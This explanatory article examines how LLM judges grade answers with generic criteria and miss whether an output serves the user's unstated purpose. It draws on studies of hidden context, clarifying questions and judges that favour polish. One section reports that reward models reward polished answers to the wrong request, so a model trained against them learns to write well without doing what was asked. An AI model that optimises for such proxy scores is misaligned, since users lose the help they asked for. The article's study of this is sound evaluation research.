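# Why generic quality judges miss whether an output serves the purpose behind a prompt, and how to measure it

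## How automated judges score an answer, and what it means to serve a purpose

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called the prompt. Developers can check some replies against an answer key, but most requests, such as explaining an idea, drafting a document or planning a trip, have no key. Since 2023, developers have usually had a second language model, called the judge, grade these replies. This practice is known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

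Much of the appeal of automated judges is their low cost. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) put the cost of a verdict at $5 from a person and a cent or less from a model. Developers use the scores to compare models, improve prompts and steer training, so any flaw the judge misses may end up in the finished product.

An answer can be accurate, clear and deep without helping the person who asked for it. A judge that checks only for those three qualities will miss this failure.

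### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model with a special prompt. A developer fills a template with the user's prompt, one or two outputs and some criteria, and asks for the verdict in a fixed format that a script can read. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one output and returns a number, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, it receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some templates add a reference answer, mainly for mathematics.

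In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs per question and sixty make 1,770. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may shift when a developer changes the judge model. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model, its prompt, the rubric, the scale, the sampling settings and any pass mark. On that view, a test of the judge covers only the exact combination that the developer tested.

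Using a language model to judge answers spread with Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and the main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the template, the judge is to be impartial, choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, and consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Similar lists are still in use. The example of an effective judge prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) scores accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. A tutorial from the chip maker NVIDIA uses helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 4.

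These criteria are generic, meaning they stay the same whatever the prompt. They are reasonable, since most people want correct and readable answers most of the time. Helpfulness even takes the user's purpose into account, as NVIDIA defines it as how well the response addresses the user's need. But the judge has only the prompt and the output, so when the prompt doesn't reveal the need, the judge has to assume a likely one.

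A template can include the missing information. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reproduces one with a separate field for the user's intent, placed before the conversation. Oddly, the template's criterion for alignment with intent refers to the request "as understood from the chat history" rather than to the intent field. The field also helps only if somebody has written down what the user wanted.

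### Checking a judge against human raters

Developers trust a judge when its verdicts match people's. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement with human ratings as the field's main test of a judge. The paper also uses expert ratings to test whether signals inside two judge models track quality better than the scores the models report.

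Zheng and colleagues set the pattern for measuring how well an automated judge agrees with people. They define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders, either GPT-4 and a person or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures for first-turn answers fall to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%.

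That comparison slightly favors the judge, for a reason given in the paper's appendix. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is one third, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. The choice of models matters more. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in ability, and the six models included LLaMA-13B, a base model with no tuning for conversation, which almost any criterion would rank last. The headline figure is therefore little evidence of how well a judge handles the hard cases, where both answers are competent but only one is useful.

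The raters saw a question, two answers and nearly the same instruction as GPT-4. The researchers had written the questions themselves. One asks for an engaging blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, but no rater needed a post to publish. Raters earned $20 for 20 questions, which the researchers estimated at about $35 an hour. At that rate, they would have spent less than two minutes on each question, enough to read the answers but hardly enough to use one for anything.

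The judge and the raters worked from the same information and looked for the same qualities. If neither was given the purpose, its absence cannot make them disagree with each other. At most it makes the raters disagree among themselves, since each may picture a different reader, and an agreement score does not separate that from carelessness or taste. The raters were also fairly open to changing their verdicts. When a vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Someone who needed the answer for a job might have been harder to persuade, though the study has no such group for comparison.

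Chatbot Arena, the other half of the same study, partly answers this complaint. On this public website, visitors type their own prompts, receive replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. These voters know what they wanted, and on a sample of 3,000 votes GPT-4 agreed with them 87% of the time excluding ties (64% including ties). That is decent evidence that a judge can often guess the purpose well enough. But visitors can vote without trying to use either reply, and a high average can hide a class of prompts on which the judge is regularly wrong. *Dear Algo* points out that agreement does not calibrate individual scores. A judge may rank answers much as people do and still give a 4 out of 5 to something nobody can use.

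### Purpose, fit and blind spots

Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, illustrates the gap with the task of explaining the molecular mechanisms of DNA to senior software engineers. One output is a standard textbook account of the biology. The other explains the biology through programming concepts the engineers use every day. It compares DNA to class definitions (the templates from which a program builds its objects), codons (the three-letter units of the genetic code) to function calls, and protein synthesis to compilation (the step that turns source code into something a machine can run). It also covers CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and applications in bioinformatics software.

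The generic criteria give little reason to prefer the second output, even though it was written for these readers. The textbook account is accurate, probably more so than the analogy, since a codon is only loosely like a function call. It can also be clear, well organized and detailed. Yet a judge that Peng instructed to consider the user's goal scored the second output two points higher on a five-point scale. For a biology student revising for an exam, the order would plausibly reverse. The case is little more than an illustration, because the two outputs came from different prompts, one a short request and the other a detailed one that named the engineers as the audience. Peng also concedes that the study had no statement of what the user wanted that was independent of the prompts.

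The *purpose* of a prompt is what the user wants the output for, including its audience and how the user will use it. Papers often call this "intent" or "goal". *Fit* is how well an output serves that purpose. A purpose imposes requirements on the output whether or not the prompt states them. A word limit in the prompt is a stated requirement. If the prompt just asks for an explanation and the audience is programmers, building on what programmers already know is an unstated requirement.

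A *blind spot* is a kind of case in which a judge's scores rank outputs differently from their fit. This is a different fault from unreliability. A judge can return different scores for the same answer on different runs, and Saha and colleagues model each score as

X = s + ε,

where s is the answer's true quality and ε is random error with an average of zero. Average enough runs and the result closes in on s. The model assumes that the judge's errors cancel out, and in a blind spot they do not. A judge that treats the DNA explanation as meant for a biology student will probably do so on the thirtieth run as on the first, and averaging only makes the wrong number more precise.

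Fit also differs from several qualities that are easier to measure, including instruction-following. Peng reports that a model answered a request about a "strategic penalty decision" with a literary essay on the tension between legal and moral frameworks. According to Peng, the user needed a decision framework that practitioners could apply at work. The essay was on topic, and the short prompt gave no instructions that it could have broken.

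An answer can be factually accurate and still not serve its purpose, as with the textbook account of DNA given to the engineers. An answer with small errors can also serve its purpose well. In *Automatic language and information processing*, the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones (2001) observed that how good an automatic transcript of speech must be depends on why somebody is reading it. Small errors matter little to a person who is skimming transcripts for recordings of possible interest, so a more accurate transcript may serve that reader no better.

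User satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether an answer serves its purpose, though it is the most tempting substitute because the user presumably knows the purpose. For example, a traveller might ask for a list of the documents a visa application needs, receive a tidy and friendly one, and rate it highly, only for the consulate to reject the application because the list omitted a form. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard on usability, defines effectiveness separately from satisfaction, as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals. It also notes that users may be unaware of an error in their use of a product.

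### The same distinction before language models

Researchers who evaluated language software ran into this problem decades ago. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on a talk by Spärck Jones, quotes the central distinction from Galliers and Spärck Jones's *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (1993). Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's own objective, while extrinsic criteria relate to its function within a "set-up", meaning the system together with the setting in which people use it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one. If the evaluation covers the program and its editors together, the extrinsic question becomes whether the final translation is good enough for some purpose, such as scanning foreign literature.

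Accuracy, clarity and depth are intrinsic criteria in this sense, and fit is an extrinsic one. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Spärck Jones argued that intrinsic evaluation is of limited value for generic systems, which need extensive extrinsic evaluation in a variety of environments. Her example was a general-purpose language engine, and a chat assistant that answers anyone's questions on any subject is surely more generic than that.

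In the same paper, Spärck Jones anticipated the trouble with raters. She reserved the name "test collection" for document retrieval data in which the user who submitted the query also judges which documents are relevant. If a set of librarians agrees on the judgements instead, she called it a "checking collection", and she warned against drawing the same conclusions from both. The graduate students who rated MT-Bench answers are in the librarians' position, while voters on Chatbot Arena are closer to the user with the query. By 2001 she was complaining that the big government-run evaluations had largely eliminated the user. She advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role", and said the crucial question was what people were doing when they searched, and why.

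Usability engineering reached a similar conclusion. ISO describes usability as an outcome, "not an attribute of a product". That outcome depends on the *context of use*: the particular users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment. The standard also separates a goal, which is an intended outcome, from a task, which is a set of activities undertaken to reach it. Prompts mostly describe tasks, such as "Explain DNA", and a judge can grade how well a model performed the task without knowing the goal.

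Since the distinction is this old, generic criteria are probably popular because they save money and effort. An automated judge can apply them without any users. Resnik and Lin (2010) describe a more faithful test of a search engine, which would bring real users into a laboratory, have them find the answers to set questions, and measure the quality of their answers, the time they took and their satisfaction. They add that an extrinsic evaluation without such users may still not reflect real-world quality closely enough.

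A judge can fail to account for the purpose of an output in four ways. The prompt may not show what the user wants the output for. The judge may have this information but still reward length, formatting or a confident tone over what the user asked for. The criteria may be wrong for the prompt, even if someone wrote them specifically for it. Finally, developers may tune the judge to the wrong standard of success, by matching it to the opinions of people who had no use for the answer or who liked it before they found out whether it worked.

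## What a judge cannot know when the prompt leaves out the purpose

Suppose a judge has to choose between two explanations of DNA, one for general readers and one for software engineers, and the prompt doesn't mention the audience. The numbers here are invented. Of the people who send this prompt, 70% are general readers and 30% are engineers. On a five-point scale of fit, the general text is worth 5 to a general reader and 2 to an engineer. The engineers' text is worth 2 to a general reader and 5 to an engineer. Averaged over everyone who sends the prompt, the two texts are worth

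general text: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

engineers' text: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9

A judge that doesn't know who is asking should therefore pick the general text, and it will be wrong for 30% of users.

A cleverer judge could not improve on this. Its verdict can depend only on what it sees, and the prompt and the two texts look the same whoever sent the prompt. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the general text. It is then right for a general reader with probability q and right for an engineer with probability 1 − q, so the share of users for whom it is right is

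0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is largest when q = 1, at 70%. Longer reasoning or more runs can change q but cannot push the error below 30%. A judge that knew the purpose could pick a text worth 5 points for each user, so users lose an average of 0.9 points when the purpose is missing. All of that loss falls on the engineers, who lose 3 points each.

The 70% and 30% are shares of the people who send this exact prompt. If the prompt mentioned a programming language, perhaps 95% of the people sending it would be engineers, and the unavoidable error would fall to 5%. So a short prompt is not always a problem, and GPT-4's agreement with Chatbot Arena voters suggests that the most likely purpose is often the right one. Human raters who see only the prompt and the outputs can't know the purpose either, so a judge can agree with them every time and still be wrong for every engineer who sends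 the original prompt.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the general problem of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's preferences but is not an input to the model that learns to score answers. They prove that the standard way of learning scores from people's choices between pairs of answers combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The resulting score depends on how many people prefer an answer but not on how much they care.

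The difference matters when the stakes are unequal. Suppose general readers value the general text at 5 and the engineers' text at 4, while engineers value them at 1 and 5. The engineers' text has the higher average value, 4.3 to 3.8, but the general text wins the Borda count because 70% of users prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly high-income customers. Few of them want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who depend on the grant. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that follows a written prompt, but a developer who checks such a judge against majority votes is using a test with the same weakness.

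### How often prompts leave out what matters

The largest count comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets that developers use to compare models. About 70% of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena and 57 from MT-Bench. The researchers developed a set of types by reading prompts, and GPT-4o then labelled each prompt with every type that applied.

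| Type | Example | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

An incomplete prompt lacks a fact that any answer needs, as when someone asks how their savings will grow without giving an interest rate. Only 18% of prompts are of this kind, so the case for widespread underspecification rests mostly on the 76% that are open-ended. That category is very broad, and it includes prompts that a grader may be able to judge without more information. For example, a grader may still be able to tell a good summary of mRNA research from a bad one, even though many different summaries would be acceptable. A later step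 in the same study gives a more useful figure. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each used to classify whether context about the user or the request would help in answering, and all three classified 1,881 prompts, or 53%, as ones where it would. These are only model classifications, though requiring all three to agree makes the test fairly strict.

Questions with an answer key have the problem too. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a model to find underspecified questions in several common question-answering benchmarks, and it flagged between 16% and more than 50% of the questions. When they rewrote the flagged questions to be fully specified and left the answer keys unchanged, models scored consistently higher. Presumably, some of the answers previously marked wrong were correct under another reading of the question.

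Both counts rely on a model's opinion of what is missing, whereas Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked at what users themselves added later. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. In 203 conversations, the researcher reworded the question after reading an answer, and in 176 of these the final version added information. Of those 176, 45% added limits of scope such as a period or population, 37% added precise technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer such as criteria or format. The results show that users often leave out things they turn out to want, sometimes because they don't yet know the right term. They don't show how common underspecified prompts are, because the study selected conversations in which somebody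 had rewritten the question.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and ran three agents on the full and shortened versions. A judge scored every report against the full question. Removing the scope or blurring the terms lowered the scores substantially for most agents and benchmarks. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, did not change significantly even when the researchers removed all of this information at once. The reports were as well supported as before but answered a different question, which a judge that saw only the shortened question and checked the citations would have missed.

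Leaving out preferences caused a smaller drop, which was often not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that audience and format matter most, at least for research reports, but it is weak because only 150 of the benchmark questions stated a preference that the researchers could remove.

### Giving the judge the missing context

If missing information causes the error, supplying it should change the verdicts. *Contextualized Evaluations* tests this most directly. Malaviya and colleagues wrote the context as follow-up questions with answers, as though the assistant had asked the user for details. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is yes. For a five-day trip through Switzerland, the follow-ups cover budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. Follow-ups can concern the user, such as age or expertise,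 or the request, such as length or whether the user is learning a tool for work or as a hobby.

Models wrote the follow-up questions and a set of possible answers to each. The researchers kept only the questions that three models all rated important, about nine per prompt. They then had 251 people check the contexts for 154 prompts, with three people per prompt. By majority vote, these people judged about 76% of the questions important, and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. For the experiments, GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. Because these answers describe a plausible user rather than the person who sent the prompt, the study can show whether context changes a verdict, but not whether the new verdict is right for that person.

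The experiment had three settings:

- **No context:** the models write their answers from the prompt alone, and the graders see only the prompt and the answers. This is the standard procedure.
- **Judge-only context:** the answers are written from the prompt alone, but the graders also see the context.
- **Shared context:** the models and the graders both see it.

The researchers compared three pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in 2024. Five other models judged each pair. Human raters graded 100 examples per pair in each setting, with three raters per example.

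Context made graders agree more. Agreement here is the share of verdicts that match the majority verdict on the same example. With judge-only context, it rose from 64–73% to 75–81% for model judges, depending on the pair, and from 66–71% to 71–75% for human raters. All the gains for model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six gains for human raters was, and it came from the shared-context setting. The human figures also show less agreement than they seem to, because a two-to-one split among three raters already scores 67%.

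Graders also gave different reasons for their verdicts when they had context. GPT-4o sorted their explanations into surface reasons (such as clarity, tone, formatting and length) and content reasons (such as relevance, correctness and use of the context). Surface reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common with context.

The instructions probably account for part of both results, because they changed along with the context. Without context, the model judge only has to pick the better response. With context, it has to check every follow-up answer, choose the response that incorporates more of them, and name the relevant parts of the context in its explanation. Human raters also had to mark each item before giving an overall preference. Any shared checklist would tend to make graders agree, and an instruction to cite the context will produce more explanations that cite it.

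The study did not pair the new instructions with somebody else's context, a condition that would separate the two effects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a related check on judges that decide whether requests and answers are safe. Adding completely irrelevant information left most of those judges about as accurate as before. This makes it less likely that extra text alone changes verdicts, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the checklist.

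### Which rankings changed, and for whom

The win rates are the study's best-known result. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons won by the first and second model in each pair. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Pair | Context | Human raters | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 40 / 49 | 39 / 53 |
| | Judge-only | 41 / 51 | 54 / 46 |
| | Shared | 53 / 33 | 68 / 32 |
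| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | None | 59 / 38 | 47 / 47 |
| | Judge-only | 46 / 36 | 45 / 55 |
| | Shared | 56 / 24 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | None | 39 / 54 | 55 / 39 |
| | Judge-only | 37 / 50 | 47 / 53 |
| | Shared | 49 / 34 | 64 / 36 |

Malaviya and colleagues show that context can flip the ranking of two models. Only their judge-only setting, where the judge sees the context but the answering models do not, isolates what a judge misses, because the answers stay the same and only the grader's information changes. In that setting, the model judges reversed their ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini and of Gemma and Jamba, and moved from a near tie between Llama and Claude to a preference for Llama. Human raters did not reverse their ranking of any of these three pairs.

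The human rankings did reverse in the shared-context setting, for GPT-4o against Gemini and for Gemma against Jamba, but the models had written new answers using the context. The reversals show that GPT-4o and Gemma adapted better to a described user. This is useful for choosing a model, but it is not evidence that raters had misjudged the original answers.

Judge-only context also did not consistently bring model judges closer to people. With the context, the judges came to share people's preference for Jamba over Gemma. When comparing GPT-4o with Gemini, they agreed with people before they saw the context and disagreed afterwards. When comparing Claude with Llama, they went from undecided to preferring the model that people ranked lower.

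Once they had context, model judges declared a tie in fewer than 1% of comparisons, down from 6–8%. People declared ties more often in two of the three model pairs, reaching 18% for Claude and Llama. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the judges rely on explicit checks, which magnify small differences, while people see that both answers take the context into account and don't clearly prefer either. A judge that checks nine items will usually find a winner, even if the answers differ only on one item that makes no difference to the user.

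But the human sample is small. GPT-4o's loss to Gemini without context corresponds to 33 wins against 40, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the raters could have missed a moderate reversal. The study suggests that context strongly affects what model judges prefer, but leaves open whether it makes them better judges of fit.

### Which users a default answer suits

When a prompt is underspecified, the model answering it has to assume a reader, just as a judge does. Malaviya and colleagues studied who that reader tends to be. They took 12 attributes, including expertise, age, income and culture, and for each selected up to 1,000 prompts where the attribute mattered but wasn't specified. GPT-4o answered the prompts without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to each kind of user, for example to users at each level of expertise from complete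 beginner to expert.

The default answers suited people with a basic understanding better than experts. They also scored higher for Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The researchers call this a possible bias toward "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) users.

Human ratings give the pattern weak to moderate support. Raters scored answers to 25 prompts for each of three attributes, and the researchers compared those scores with Gemini's using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the claim about income rests almost entirely on one model's ratings of what poorer people would find relevant. The finding about expertise is more plausible on its face, but the researchers did not check it with human raters.

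If the pattern is real, it makes the unavoidable error worse in practice. The engineers in the invented example lost out because they were a minority of those asking. A default reader may instead come from habits that a model learned in training, and it could then be a poor fit for most of the people asking. When the writer and the judge share the same default, the judge will approve the writer's assumption.

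### Tests on newer models

All the models in *Contextualized Evaluations* date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are out of date. Two later studies repeat the judge-only test on more recent models, and both find large effects.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then scored each piece of advice for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. Its instructions were nearly identical in both cases, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier study. When o3 scored the advice for a highly vulnerable client instead of a generic user, the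 score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health advice and hardly changed on financial advice. For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose toward 6.

Real users might mention their debts or illnesses in the prompt, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. It made no significant difference whether the facts were those professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to share.

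Nobody compared these scores with expert judgments, so the two-point drop may be too large. A profile full of hardships may lead a judge to mark down almost any advice. Adding a profile can't by itself explain the drop, though, because scores for clients with low vulnerability did not fall.

The other study, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), reports an even larger swing. Models solved short programming problems, and judges compared the solutions for four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. If only one solution passed the tests, it won. Otherwise the judges compared qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted by what that user cared about. When judges compared the same answers to the original prompts for each user, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of cases for the beginner and 91% for the advanced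 developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor.

As in the DNA calculation, a single ranking of the two models would be badly wrong for somebody, but here the verdicts were measured rather than made up. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate for that user rose from 3% to 77%, compared with 6% after neutral rewording. GPT-5.1, the stronger model, could teach a beginner well once the prompt showed that a beginner was asking.

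But the size of the swing depends heavily on the pair of models. For two Qwen models, the first model's win rate ranged only from 38% to 62% across the four users, presumably because their answers were more alike. The researchers also wrote the user descriptions themselves, including what each user prefers, so the judges were partly applying preferences they had been given. On the original prompts, judges and human raters agreed 89% of the time, but that check covered just 24 comparisons, which the researchers had filtered to make them easier to grade. For the rewritten prompts, the human check was inconclusive. The section "Judging for a particular user" covers how well a judge can stand in for a described user.

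### When the best reply is a question

So far the judge has had to choose between finished answers, but a good human expert might respond to a vague request by asking who the explanation is for. In the DNA example, a question that reveals the audience lets the assistant give everyone a text worth 5, compared with an average of 4.1 for the best guess. Asking is worthwhile if the delay and effort reduce the value to the average user by less than 0.9 points. If 95% of users were general readers, the best guess would be worth 4.85, and that reduction would have to be less than 0.15. Whether the objection holds for a vague prompt therefore depends on how mixed the users are and how much a wrong guess would hurt them.

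A judge that applies generic criteria to a single reply cannot easily assess the value of a clarifying question, which has no depth or completeness and contains no facts to check. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that human raters have the same difficulty. Developers usually ask raters to rank only the assistant's next message, which makes a question hard to value and may favor answers that look complete but assume too much. If so, models trained on those rankings will learn to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

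Zhang and colleagues propose judging a reply by the final answer it leads to. If the reply is a question, a simulated user with a particular intended meaning responds, and the model then gives its final answer. The reply that satisfies the most users wins, and a direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions. In the DNA case, the question would satisfy every user and the best direct answer would satisfy 70%. Small models trained this way improved by 4 to 5 percent on F1, a measure of how well their answers matched those that different users expected. The experiment used short factual questions with known answers, and the simulated user had the expected answer to work from. A real user who wants help with a strategy document may not be able to say what is missing.

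Older models rarely asked clarifying questions in tests. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time, though they also flagged many clear questions. When asked simply to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. A judge built on such a model might likewise notice that a prompt is missing something when told to check, but otherwise score the output without mentioning it.

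The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested, including one built on the newer GPT-5.4, most often showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. This lets the user see the guess, but in three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. This is probably because agents notice the worst gaps, where any guess is risky, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Still, a judge should not credit a stated assumption as if it were the missing fact.

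Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, which creates another measurement problem. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation immediately. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement in the participant's instructions, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one week.

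The people who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just expressed, while the other group got a random choice between options. But the faulty recommendations broke a requirement in both groups. People who had answered questions accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). A developer who scores clarifying questions by user satisfaction will therefore overrate them, and should check the final answer against the user's requirements.

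## Whether judges follow the request or the polish

A judge can correctly identify what the user asked for and still choose the wrong answer because it reads better. Good answers tend to be fluent, well organized, confident and fairly long, so a judge that rewards this polish will usually be right, except when the better-written answer is less useful.

### A polished answer to the wrong request

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of this weakness. Each of its 419 items pairs an instruction with two outputs, only one of which follows the instruction. The 100 "natural" items come from existing datasets, after heavy filtering and correction. In the 319 "adversarial" items, the output that doesn't follow the instruction often has the more attractive style.

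The largest adversarial group, called Neighbor, has 134 items. To make each one, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a closely related one that asked for something different. A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction. The competing output was an existing answer to the related instruction, usually from a stronger model. The judge saw the original instruction with both outputs, and to be correct it had to choose the weak model's plain answer over the better-written answer to the related instruction.

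The researchers also showed each candidate item to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were correct. The remaining items are therefore unusually hard for a 2023 judge, but they are easy for people. Pairs of researchers who had not built the items agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial ones.

When asked only to pick the better output, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural items, 73.1% of the adversarial items and 64.2% of the Neighbor items, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the problem seems to have been the judge's priorities rather than its understanding, since a short list of general rules, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%. Having GPT-4 also write its own criteria and a reference answer gave the best result, 82.8%. With the rules alone, reasoning before the verdict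 lowered the score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the more polished output even more strongly.

Reward models, which score outputs during training, did much worse. One trained on human preferences was right on 38% of the adversarial items. Another, trained on simulated preferences, was right on 17.9% of the Neighbor items, so it favored the answer to the wrong request more than four times in five. A model trained against such scores will learn to write well rather than to do what the user asked.

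Newer small judges still make many errors on the adversarial items. In *VERA* (2026), judges with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters scored 65% and 70% on them after a new kind of training, compared with 60% and 57% for the best competing method. Those scores are a poor guide to the largest current judges, which are far more capable. Developers can also help a judge by telling it what to look for. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a checklist for Neighbor items that requires the judge to confirm that an answer "solves the stated task, not a similar neighbor". A high score with that checklist wouldn't show how the judge performs without it.

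### Which qualities predict a judge's choice

LLMBar shows when a judge picks the wrong answer but not which qualities it rewarded. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for 21 judges, using 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each judge picked the answer it thought was better in each pair. In separate calls, it also reported which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, formatting and correctness. *JudgeProfile* asked about every attribute twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept the result only if the judge named the same answer both times.

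They then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choices from its own attribute readings:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no stable reading. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and b captures any constant lean toward one side. Each weight w measures how strongly an attribute goes with the judge's choice when the other 86 attributes stay the same.

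The table shows the average size of some of these weights, scaled so that a typical attribute scores 1. The last column shows how often two judges that picked different winners still agreed about which answer had more of the attribute.

| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement despite different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (penalized) | 5.4 | 92% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 66% |
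| Strategy quality | 3.0 | 68% |
| Instruction adherence | 2.3 | 75% |
| Clarity | 1.6 | 70% |
| Conciseness | 1.3 | 77% |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 84% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 93% |
| Audience adaptation | 0.7 | 75% |
| Detail level | 0.6 | 93% |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 85% |
| Depth | 0.3 | 90% |

This seems encouraging, because the typical judge gives correctness and instruction adherence several times as much weight as length or formatting.

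But the attribute readings come from the same judge as the verdict. If polish leads a judge to rate an answer as correct, the formula will attribute the effect to correctness instead of polish. The last column fits this possibility. Two judges that choose different winners nearly always agree about which answer is longer, but they agree about which is more correct only 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Correctness is also harder to assess than length, so the pattern doesn't prove that polish is responsible. The small weight on depth may also be misleading, because depth, detail and completeness tend to rise together, and the formula can divide their joint effect among them until each looks minor.

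Audience adaptation is one of the attributes closest to fit, and judges could seldom assess it. On average, a judge gave a stable reading for it in 30% of pairs, compared with 65% for verbosity. Most prompts probably give too little information about the reader.

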